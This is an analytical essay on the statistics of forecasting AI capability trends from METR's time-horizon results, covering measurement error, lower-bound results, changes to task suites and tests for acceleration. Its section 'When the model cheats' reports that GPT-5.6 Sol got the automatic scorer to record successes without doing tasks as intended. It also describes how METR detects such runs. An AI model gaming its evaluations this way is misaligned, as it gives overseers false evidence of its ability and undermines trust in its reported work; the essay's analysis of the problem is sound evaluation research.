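The error also cancels out when a forecaster compares a METR result with a forecast in METR's own units. It matters when forecasting the date AI will manage a real month of work, because at four months per doubling it could shift that date by nearly five months. A forecaster should therefore add this error once, at the end. Adding it separately to each of 20 models would make it seem to average out, from 1.2 doublings to 0.27, but more models do not reduce it.

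A common criticism of the METR chart also concerns the human times. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026) that METR took them from an exceedingly small and biased sample of people. This would affect the slope only if the kind of person varied with task length. For example, stronger professionals may have taken on the harder tasks, and an ordinary professional would then need longer for the long tasks than METR recorded. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. METR does report that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted its machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, so skill was not constant across the suite.

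The horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is roughly 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If METR's times for the longest tasks are half what they should be, the horizon actually doubled 8.5 times, or once every 4.1 months. Barry's 36% noise correction instead lengthens the doubling time to 5.1 months. Nobody yet knows which of the two effects is larger.

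Leaving failed human attempts out of METR's data makes tasks look shorter than they are, because people who gave up on a task or got it wrong would probably have needed longer. Counting these attempts raises horizons by about as much as Barry's noise adjustment lowers the newest ones. There is therefore a stronger case for marking down the latest model *relative to older ones* than for thinking its horizon is too long in absolute terms.

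Luck in the choice of tasks is also partly shared between models. If a suite happens to contain tasks that suit AI, every model scores well on it. METR calculates each model's interval separately, so the interval includes uncertainty from this shared luck. A forecast built on the same suite already reflects that luck, so in this respect the published interval is too wide for comparing models on one suite. If half of the variance behind the standard error of 0.90 is shared, the trend line in the first example should rise by 0.34 doublings instead of 0.22.

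The October 2026 critique by Nguyen and Fithian concerns an error that all models share but that affects some far more than others. They refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with curves that let difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. Their two versions did better than METR's best-performing curve on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy they used. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those models' horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

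The critique gives little reason to change the estimate for a new frontier model, but it does affect how much weight a result deserves. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI, so a small measurement error can produce a large jump in the horizon. Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours could contain another such stretch. If they do, a large jump there would deserve less weight than the same jump elsewhere.

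They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons (R² of 0.996). METR's chart therefore seems to rank and space the models sensibly, even where its units are questionable.

### When the result is only a lower bound

In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the top of the old suite's reliable range, and none of its tasks is longer than 30 hours. Statisticians call a lower bound like this a censored observation. If a patient is still alive when a five-year medical study ends, the researchers record a survival time of at least five years, because recording exactly five would make the treatment look worse than it is.

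With an ordinary result, a forecaster asks how likely each possible trend level was to produce exactly that number. With a censored one, the question is how likely it was to produce that number *or anything higher*. If m is the forecast in log₂ hours, s is the combined standard deviation of the trend, scatter and measurement error, and 4 is log₂ of 16, the formula for that probability is

P(result of 16 hours or more) = Φ((m − 4)/s)

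where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point. The interval for Mythos Preview implies a standard error of 0.69 doublings. With the same trend uncertainty and scatter as before, s is 0.90. The table compares the two ways of updating the trend level.

| Forecast before the result | Updated, if entered as exactly 16 hours | Updated, if entered as 16 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
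| 12 hours | 13.1 hours | 14.9 hours |
| 24 hours | 21.2 hours | 26.1 hours |
| 48 hours | 34.2 hours | 48.8 hours |

In the bottom row, someone who expected 48 hours learns almost nothing from "at least 16", but entering the result as exactly 16 cuts the forecast by more than a quarter. Lower bounds can also come from limits on time and computing, such as the UK AI Security Institute's cap on the number of tokens (chunks of text) a model may use in its cyber tests.

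The bound is still uncertain. The interval extends down to 8.5 hours, so the true horizon may well be below 16 hours, and the calculation above allows for this by including the measurement error. The upper end of 55 hours is less reliable because estimating it requires extending the curve well beyond the longest task.

The Mythos result caused alarm on social media. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that METR's task suite was exhausted only at 50% success, with plenty of room left at 80%. The 80% figure depends less on the longest tasks, but it is more sensitive to the choice of curve, and for Opus 4.6 reasonable curves gave estimates that differed by a factor of two. Marcus's comparison with the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better check, because the index doesn't share METR's shortage of long tasks. Mythos was not far off trend on that index, according to a graph by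 Ramez Naam. When METR can offer only a lower bound, the index should have more influence on the estimate than usual.

### When the model cheats

Confidence intervals don't capture how much METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied with the scoring method. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR looks for cheating with language models and keyword searches, and then several people review the suspicious runs.

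An evaluator who finds a run in which the model cheated can count it as a failure, discard it or count it as a success. Counting it as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. Discarding it can make the model look too capable, because the model may cheat mostly on tasks it can't otherwise solve.

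The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, which is about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR published them about four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon. Over that period, a value of 11.3 hours would suggest that progress had stopped, 71 would imply a doubling time of about 1.6 months, and 270 would imply one of less than a month. Averaging the three values doesn't help, because their geometric mean, about 60 hours, is not the model's horizon under any of the three rules.

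The forecaster has to decide which ability the trend should track. If it tracks how much work people could safely hand over to the model, a cheating run is a failure. If it tracks what the model could do if it tried honestly, a cheating run provides almost no information, and the 11.3 hours is best treated as a rough lower bound. The two larger values are also far above 16 hours, the longest estimate for which METR trusted the suite. Anyone who fits a trend through GPT-5.6 Sol should fit it once under each rule and publish all the results.

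### The bias from plotting only records

A frontier trend usually includes only models that set a new record when they came out, so it selects for lucky measurements as well as capable models. Suppose three companies release models at about the same time, each with a true horizon of 10 hours, and the measurement errors are independent. The highest of the three results will on average be 0.85 standard errors too high. That makes the apparent record about 11.9 hours if the standard error is 0.3 doublings, and about 17 hours if it is 0.9.

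If the bias stayed constant, it would raise the trend line without changing its slope. But METR's errors grew as models approached the end of its suite. If the standard error rises from 0.3 to 0.9 doublings over two years, with three such contenders at each end, the bias grows by half a doubling. A true doubling time of four months would then appear to be 3.7 months. The real bias is probably smaller, because errors that all three models share, such as those from a suite that suits AI, don't affect which one scores highest.

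Selection can also bias estimates downward. METR publishes a horizon only when it is confident in the estimate, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026 the list still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If the missing models include some that were too capable for the suite to measure, the published frontier is too low. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes longer tasks, but its title still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

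A forecaster can avoid the upward bias by choosing the models before looking at their horizons, for instance by taking every flagship release from the leading companies. An evaluator with access to the individual results can instead pick the record-holders using half of the task families and estimate their horizons from the other half. Luck on the first half then doesn't affect the numbers in the chart, though each estimate is noisier because it uses fewer tasks.

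## When the test changes as well as the models

In January 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 after METR replaced its task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The drop did not come from new models, because every model METR ran on the new suite already had an estimate on the old one.

Changing the tasks in a test can change a model's score even if the model stays the same, because the score depends on the mix of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks unaided. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs finished models for users). On a test split evenly between the two, the agents would score 52%. If monitoring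 made up only a fifth of the test, they would score 36%.

A new mix of tasks changes the doubling time only if it changes the time horizons of old and new models by different factors. If the oldest model's horizon halves and the newest model's doesn't change, the same period contains one more doubling than before.

To find out how much of a revision comes from the test, an evaluator runs old models on the new suite and fits the trend twice to the models scored on both suites, once using the old suite's scores and once using the new suite's. Any difference between the two fits comes from the test or from random variation between runs. The rest of the revision comes from models the evaluator added or dropped. The evaluator can break down the difference between the fits by changing one thing at a time, such as the tasks or the software platform.

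### What METR changed

To make TH1.1, METR removed 15 of TH1's 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. The new suite has 228 tasks, 102 of them unchanged from TH1. The removed and updated tasks mostly had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. METR changed the estimated human time for 26 of the updated tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 but on only five of the 31, so a larger share of the long tasks in TH1.1 have estimated times.

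METR also moved from Vivaria, its own platform, to Inspect, an open-source one from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some would have needed extensive changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and others had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend.

The table shows the result. (All figures in this comparison are from January, before METR's March correction to its regularization.)

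| Period | Doubling time, TH1 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Change in doubling time | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | none | none |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | −21% | +26% |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | −19% | +23% |

Under TH1.1, the estimated growth rate since 2023 rose by 26%, from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings a year. METR described progress as "20% more rapid", but 20% is the fall in the doubling time.

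The choice of scale also affects how precise the new estimate looks. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 narrowed from 129–211 days to 107–161 days, but in doublings per year it widened slightly, from 1.73–2.83 to 2.27–3.41. The added long tasks gave METR tighter estimates of the newest models' horizons but not of the growth rate, so a forecaster should give the new rate about the same weight as the old one.

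### Which models tilted the line

The quickest check uses only the two ends of the series. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, fell from 5.4 minutes on TH1 to 3.5 on TH1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, rose from 289 minutes to 320. The number of doublings between them is

TH1: log₂(289/5.4) = 5.74

TH1.1: log₂(320/3.5) = 6.51

GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 were released 986 days apart, and the revised estimates shorten the doubling time between them from 172 days to 151. The revision adds 0.77 doublings, of which log₂(5.4/3.5) = 0.63 come from lowering GPT-4's estimate and log₂(320/289) = 0.15 from raising Opus 4.5's. About four-fifths of the change therefore comes from re-estimating a model that was almost three years old.

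The endpoints alone give a smaller change than METR's regression, because the estimates for the models in between moved too. METR published estimates on both suites for six models that had the longest horizon to date when they were released. A straight line fitted to those six gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1 and 137 on TH1.1, a 26% rise in the growth rate. METR's full comparison gives the same rise, so the change in the set of models explains very little of it. The last column below divides the change in slope among the six models, based on how far each estimate moved and how far the model's release date is from the average date.

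| Model | Released | TH1 | TH1.1 | Share of change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 33% |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min | 1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min | 5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min | 5% |

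The two versions of GPT-4 account for almost three-quarters of the change. The later one is the only model in the table whose new horizon is outside its old 95% interval (4.0 to 16.1 minutes). Without that version, the growth rate rises by 19% instead of 26%. A forecaster deciding whether to believe the faster trend should therefore examine the short tasks, where GPT-4's horizon lies, as well as the long ones that METR added.

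GPT-4 can't explain the shorter doubling time since 2024, because both versions of it came out in 2023. But most of the change again comes from an old model, GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Its estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to about 5. The doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 went from 113 days to 93, close to METR's regression figures, and GPT-4o's lower estimate accounts for about 85% of the extra growth.

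### The effect of the platform

An evaluation platform gives the model its prompts and tools, so changing the platform can change the scores even if the tasks stay the same. METR tested this by running five models on the TH1 tasks on both Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes on Vivaria and 270 on Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates on Vivaria. METR concluded that the platform explains a relatively small share of the changes in horizons.

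That conclusion looks right for the trend since 2023. METR ran the first version of GPT-4 on the new tasks using the old platform, just before the model was withdrawn, so none of the fall in its estimate from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes comes from the change of platform.

The platform may have mattered more for the trend since 2024. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect. Switching platforms alone therefore cuts the doubling time between GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 from 113 days to 102, and changing the tasks then cuts it to 93. Each step accounts for half of the increase in the growth rate. This calculation uses two models, and GPT-4o's interval runs from 2.8 to 12.4 minutes, so it is only a reason to doubt that the platform's share was small.

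The split can also depend on the order of the steps. METR ran o3 in all four combinations of tasks and platform:

| o3's horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| TH1 tasks | 94 min | 78 min |
| TH1.1 tasks | 116 min | 119 min |

Switching the platform first lowers the horizon by 16 minutes, and the new tasks then raise it by 41. If the tasks change first, they raise it by 22 minutes, and the platform then adds 3. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average each change's effect across the two orders. On the logarithmic scale, the averages are +0.46 doublings for the tasks and −0.12 for the platform.

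METR has not published a similar split between the tasks it corrected and the tasks it added. Its data on both suites are public, so anyone could refit the trend on the 102 unchanged tasks, then add the corrected tasks, and then the new ones. This would show how much of the faster growth comes from correcting tasks and how much from adding new ones.

### Why the long-run figure stayed the same

METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so its trend from 2019 combines TH1 estimates for those three models with TH1.1 estimates for all later ones. The doubling time on this combined trend is 196 days, the same as before.

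This stability is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4's estimate has little effect on the slope of a line that starts in 2019. The line since 2023 starts with GPT-4, so lowering that estimate makes the line steeper. In the longer series, GPT-4 is near the middle, so lowering its estimate creates a dip instead, with slower growth before GPT-4 and faster growth after it. METR noticed that the stitched points were slightly further from a straight line than the old ones.

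Part of the dip could come from the change of test suite. If GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had also taken the new suite, and had fallen by the same 35% as the first version of GPT-4, the long-run doubling time would be roughly 185 days. Nobody knows whether they would have fallen, so until someone runs them on the new suite, the dip is poor evidence that progress sped up after GPT-4. A test for a break in the trend should not use a series that changes suites at the suspected date of the break.

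### News, noise and new definitions

Economists have the same problem with national accounts, where the first estimate of a quarter's output may change several times. In a 1986 paper on US gross national product, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro asked whether such revisions were news or noise. A revision is news if the first figure was the best possible forecast of the final one and the statisticians learned something later. In that case, nobody could have predicted the revision from the first figure. A revision is noise if the first figure was the final one plus a measurement error. Unusually high first figures then tend to come down, and unusually low ones tend to go up. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to GNP were largely unpredictable, as they would be if they were news. (News in this sense means information that reached the statisticians late. It doesn't require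 anything new to have happened in the economy, or in AI.)

Whether revisions are news or noise determines where the central estimate should be before the revision arrives. Suppose the first published estimate of the growth rate is 3.0 doublings a year, other evidence points to 2.0, and the published figure is later revised to 2.4. If revisions are news, the first estimate already takes the other evidence into account, so the forecaster should adopt 3.0 and later move to 2.4. If revisions are noise, and the first estimate deserves half the weight, the forecaster should start at 2.5 and later move by only 0.1.

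METR's horizons should behave like noisy first estimates, because METR fits each model's curve to that model's own runs and does not pull the result towards the trend. A surprisingly high horizon is therefore probably somewhat too high, and a forecaster has to adjust it towards the trend separately.

The changes between TH1 and TH1.1 don't fit this pattern, though. The later GPT-4's estimate was below the old trend line and fell further, while Opus 4.5's was above it and rose. In METR's comparison, the estimates fell for both models with short horizons and rose for all five with long ones. Seven models, two of them versions of GPT-4, are too few to prove anything, but measurement error would not normally lower the short horizons and raise the long ones. The new doubling time since 2023 is also only two days inside the old interval of 129 to 211 days, even though 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1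 come from the old suite.

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. This is a third kind of revision, in which the quantity being measured has changed. National accounts are also revised this way, for example when statisticians decide to count software as investment. A change of definition does not show that the old figure was wrong, and a forecast in the old units can stand, but it needs converting before anyone compares it with results in the new units. Extending the trend since 2024 by one year from Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of 49 hours in TH1 units and 93 hours in TH1.1 units. Someone who had forecast 49 hours in TH1 units and then saw a result of 93 hours in TH1.1 units would have no reason to think that progress had beaten the forecast.

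In TH1.1, METR both repaired faulty tasks and added new ones. METR considers the new suite better overall, so a forecaster should normally replace the old figures with the new ones. The calculation below assumes a prior of 1.71 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.40, based only on models released before 2023.

| Evidence used | Central rate, doublings a year | Doubling time | Standard deviation |
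|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 only | 2.04 | 5.9 months | 0.23 |
| TH1.1 in place of TH1 | 2.42 | 5.0 months | 0.24 |
| Both, as if independent | 2.33 | 5.1 months | 0.18 |

The estimate moves by almost a month even though no company has released anything, because the old estimate combined the prior with a measurement that METR has since replaced. Using both suites gives a similar centre but a standard deviation that is much too small, because most of the models and tasks are the same in both.

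### Longer and more open-ended tasks

TH1.1 still had too few hard tasks. METR acknowledged when it released the suite that the latest models already failed relatively few of its tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explained that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less.

The capability update of 20 November 2026 made a larger change. It added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. Kinniment and colleagues use a new index, the MCI, alongside time horizons, and separately describe their robustness checks and how they estimated task difficulty. An additional index can help connect two suites, but only if it covers enough of the older models.

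A fair comparison of doubling times from two test suites uses the same models over the same period on both. METR's original paper gave a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America describes the original chart as showing four months, which is roughly the TH1.1 figure for the period since 2023. A reader who compared a doubling time from the November suite with "the original four months" would be confusing two suites and two periods.

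Task selection seems to affect the slope more than how the evaluator times the tasks. METR's new task suite in January shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%, while every treatment of human times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

Open-ended tasks could push the slope in the opposite direction from January's change. In the November update, models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Suppose an evaluator adds work of this kind to an ordinary suite, so that a third of the long tasks are impossible for every model. A model with a 12-hour horizon and a β of 1 would then have to pass three-quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 50% overall. It can do that only up to a length of four hours, so its measured horizon falls by 1.6 doublings, or more than six months of progress at four months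 per doubling. Models with horizons of a few minutes would get almost the same measurements as before, because they fail the long tasks anyway, so the trend would appear to slow down even though the models hadn't changed.

The weak results on judgement are still evidence about AI. Companies have made models better at coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is difficult to define and slow to confirm. The results give some support to the view that progress on checkable tasks carries over only partly to other tasks. But when every model fails a task, the result shows only that the models are below some level, not how quickly they are approaching it. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative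 evaluations, according to Newsroom America, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

OpenAI's internal figures are more useful for measuring change because its agents fail often but not always. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. So performance on real research work is also improving, although from a much lower level than readers would expect from METR's chart.

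### Restating the old series or starting a new one

An evaluator should restate the old series when its figures didn't correctly measure what they were meant to. For example, if a scoring script marked correct answers as failures, every affected model needs a new number to replace the old one. Most of the 68 tasks that METR removed or updated for TH1.1 fall into this category.

When the tasks represent different work, the evaluator should start a new series. In an extreme example, Naam estimates that AI systems reach 80% success on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style horizons gives an estimate 33 times the OpenAI figure. Anyone who joined the two series would see a drop of five doublings, or 20 months of progress at four months per doubling. As many as 3.3 of those doublings could come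 solely from differences in who was timed, because people who know a codebase can work up to ten times faster than the outsiders METR timed. The rest may reflect messier work, but its exact size is uncertain because Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

Statisticians sometimes join an old series to a new one by multiplying the old series by the ratio between the two at a date they share. This works if the ratio is about the same wherever the two series overlap. Between TH1 and TH1.1, it ranges from 0.42 for the later GPT-4 to 1.55 for GPT-5. Rescaling the old series by GPT-5's ratio would raise the later GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 minutes to about 13, but its horizon on the new suite is 3.6 minutes. With ratios this uneven, the evaluator has to run the old models again or keep the series separate. METR lists TH1 and TH1.1 separately on its results page, so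 readers can check a forecast against the suite the forecaster used.

Evaluators who can rerun only a few models should choose them from both ends of the period. In the six-model trend, an error of one doubling in the first GPT-4's horizon changes the growth rate by 0.29 doublings a year, while the same error in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon changes it by 0.06. The oldest models are also the first to be withdrawn, so evaluators should run them as soon as the new tasks are ready.

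## Deciding whether the trend has accelerated

There are four possible explanations when a model scores well above the trend line on a test that hasn't changed. The result may be noise. Progress may have jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The slope of the trend may have become steeper but constant. Or the slope may keep rising, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

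Results from later models should show which explanation is right. Suppose the trend line is at a horizon of 6 hours and doubles every seven months, and a new model has a measured horizon of 12 hours. The table gives the expected horizons of the frontier models that follow.

| Explanation | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 8 hours | 11 hours | 20 hours |
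| One-off jump | 16 hours | 22 hours | 39 hours |
| Steady slope of 3 doublings a year | 20 hours | 34 hours | 96 hours |
| Slope rising from 3 to 5 doublings a year | 21 hours | 40 hours | 192 hours |

If individual results scatter around these values by 0.6 doublings, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a 20-hour model after three months would be good evidence against noise but would fit the other three explanations almost equally well. Even after six months, the predictions for a jump and a steeper slope differ by only about 0.6 doublings. The predictions for a steady slope and a rising one differ by 0.25 doublings after six months and by a full doubling after a year.

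In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times larger. A company can't keep increasing the size of its models at that rate, so a jump of this kind brings forward later progress, and the next few models may fall back towards the old trend line. Todd also considered two explanations under which the acceleration would continue. AI might be learning general skills that carry over to much longer tasks, or it might already be speeding up Anthropic's research.

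The frontier trend can also steepen when no company has sped up. Todd describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Similarly, if one company's horizons double every seven months and a rival's every four, the frontier's doubling time falls from seven months to four when the rival takes the lead. The frontier does move faster after that, but a forecaster who fitted each company separately would find a constant growth rate for each.

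### How long an acceleration takes to show

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four, and a frontier model comes out on the day of the change and every two months afterwards. Results scatter independently around the line by 0.6 doublings, which is roughly the scatter and measurement error from the earlier forecasting example combined. The forecaster knows the old slope and the date of the break, and fits a new line to the models released since then. The level of that line is free, so that a one-off jump doesn't count as a steeper slope. The standard error of the new slope is

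0.6/√Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the month of each release and t̄ is the average of those months. After eight months there are five models, the sum is 40 and the standard error is 0.095 doublings a month. The two growth rates differ by 1/4 − 1/7 = 0.107 doublings a month, or 1.1 standard errors.

| Months of data | Models | Difference in standard errors | Chance of passing 1.96 | Difference if a jump is ruled out |
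|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 1.1 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 12 | 7 | 1.9 | 47% | 3.4 |
| 18 | 10 | 3.2 | 90% | 6.0 |

After eight months, a forecaster who uses the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors will miss a real acceleration of this size four times out of five. A result that is "not statistically significant" at that stage is hardly evidence that progress is steady. The last column assumes that the new line starts exactly where the old one ended. This makes detection much faster, but if the assumption is wrong, the forecaster will mistake a jump for an acceleration.

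Waiting longer helps more than having more models. Doubling the observation period at the same release rate would raise the difference, measured in standard errors, by a factor of about 2.8, compared with about 1.4 for doubling the number of releases in the same period. Smaller changes take much longer to detect. A fall in the doubling time from five months to four would need more than two and a half years of data to reach 3.2 standard errors.

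These figures are optimistic. If the old slope has a standard error of 0.17 doublings a year, as Kwa and colleagues' published interval implies, the 18-month figure falls from 3.2 to 3.0. Measurement errors also tend to grow as models approach the limit of what a task suite can measure, and the newest models strongly affect the slope. The forecaster should also leave out the model that prompted the test, because it was singled out for its high score.

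*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a far more encouraging result. Epoch AI tested the paper's method for combining benchmarks on simulated data and reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Under the assumptions above, detecting a fall in doubling time from four months to two at three standard errors would take nearly 70 frontier models in three months, or about 17 if the forecaster could rule out a jump. Detection that fast therefore needs many more models or much less noise than METR's chart offers. Combining around 40 benchmarks does reduce the noise, but the simulations also assumed a single break. Epoch AI notes that a real acceleration might be more gradual, in which case the early months would contain less evidence of it.

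### When nobody knows the break date

Forecasters usually don't know when the trend changed, so they try many dates and keep the one that fits best. Some date will nearly always look like a break, even in data that follow a straight line with random scatter. The evidence for a break at the best-fitting date therefore has to meet a higher threshold than it would for a date chosen in advance. If the search raised the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 3, the chance of detecting the acceleration above after 18 months would fall from 90% to about 60%.

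Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) handle this problem carefully in *TasteVal*. Their benchmark tests how well a model chooses and interprets experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate coding agent runs the experiments. The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is 2 for a model that needs half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested every release date with at least three models on each side as a possible break in the trend. For each date, they fitted one line to the models before it and another to the models after, then compared the pair with a single line fitted to all the models. They used an F-statistic, which is larger when splitting the data reduces the errors more. The largest value was 26.5, for a break on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. To find out how large a value could arise by chance, they repeated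 the whole search on 3,000 artificial series with no break. Fewer than one in a thousand produced a value that high.

A second measure in the same paper, the performance multiplier, shows how much searching for a date can weaken the evidence. It compares final scores, regardless of how much computing a model used to reach them. Its largest F-statistic, 7.2, fell on the same date in December 2025. For a date chosen in advance, a standard F-test on the 17 models would give a value that high by chance about 0.8% of the time. Jaffe and Sherburn put the probability at 12% after allowing for the search, so they kept a single trend line.

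Not knowing when the trend broke also makes the new slope more uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. They resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The break fell at GPT-5.2's release in only 48% of these samples and at GPT-5.4's in 20%. The resulting 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months. With the date fixed at GPT-5.2's release, it would have been 2.3 to 4.8 months.

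The interval for the new trend's speed is 2.5 to 5.2 doublings a year with the break date fixed and 2.4 to 7.1 with it re-chosen. Almost all the extra width is at the fast end, probably because a later break leaves fewer models to fit and allows a steeper line. Treating the break date as known can therefore make the fastest scenarios look far less likely than they are.

The break does not necessarily mean that AI progress as a whole sped up. Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the ECI instead of the calendar, and again found a break at GPT-5.2. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. A general acceleration would have raised both measures together and left that relationship unchanged, so something specific to this kind of research work, or to the way the benchmark measures it, must also have changed.

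### The acceleration of 2024

There is better evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI analysed ECI scores for 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 set a new record when they came out. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records, trying 5,000 possible break dates. In the best fit, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. The claim that progress became about 90% faster comes from this fit, though the 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. At 5 points per doubling, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 3.9 months, almost exactly the change in the power calculation. Epoch AI also found a smaller speed-up of 40% in METR's horizons, starting in October 2024.

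Two connected lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI used scores that penalise extra parameters. One of them, the BIC, favoured a break in the trend by a factor of about 5.7. A forecaster who had given a break a 20% chance would raise that to 59%. The BIC treats the break date as a single ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for a search over 5,000 dates. But the model with a break also had the better BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets.

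Researchers took about as long to become confident as the power calculation predicts. In March 2025, eleven months after Epoch AI's estimated break, Kwa and colleagues saw signs of a faster trend but put little weight on them. Epoch AI's data ran for 20 months after the break.

The estimated date seems too early for the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused the speed-up. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. But Epoch AI required its two trend lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a jump as well as a steeper slope, the lines could reach the higher level only by meeting earlier. At the estimated slopes, a three-point jump in September would move the meeting point back to April. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a non-reasoning model from May 2024, scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o, which was released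 11 days earlier. The interval for Gemini's score is wide, from 125 to 134, so the score is weak evidence that the faster trend began before reasoning models appeared.

Epoch AI also did not compare the break with a smooth curve, so it could not tell a sudden change from a gradual one. It searched for a break only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the release dates, so it could not have found an acceleration that began near the end of the data.

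In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader study that included smooth curves and used four measures of progress.

| Measure | What it covers | First forecasts made from | Acceleration found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks combined | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's 50% horizon, on a log scale | Mostly software tasks | January 2024 | Yes |
| Combined maths index | School competition to research-level problems | September 2024 | Yes |
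| WeirdML V2 index | Coding with five attempts and no outside tools | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one break at whatever date fitted best. The other five steepened continuously: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

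Epoch AI then used expanding-window cross-validation to test how well each curve would have predicted later models. It fitted the curves to the models released up to a cutoff, measured their errors on later ones, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. It had decided in advance that its main test would be the errors over the six months after each cutoff.

The differences between the curves might depend on one or two unusual models, so Epoch AI also dropped each model in turn and checked whether another curve became the best. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best-performing curves. Epoch AI presents this as a rough check of stability, not a formal statistical test. It also repeated the study with four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to stop more frequent releases from looking like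 faster progress, and its broad conclusions did not change.

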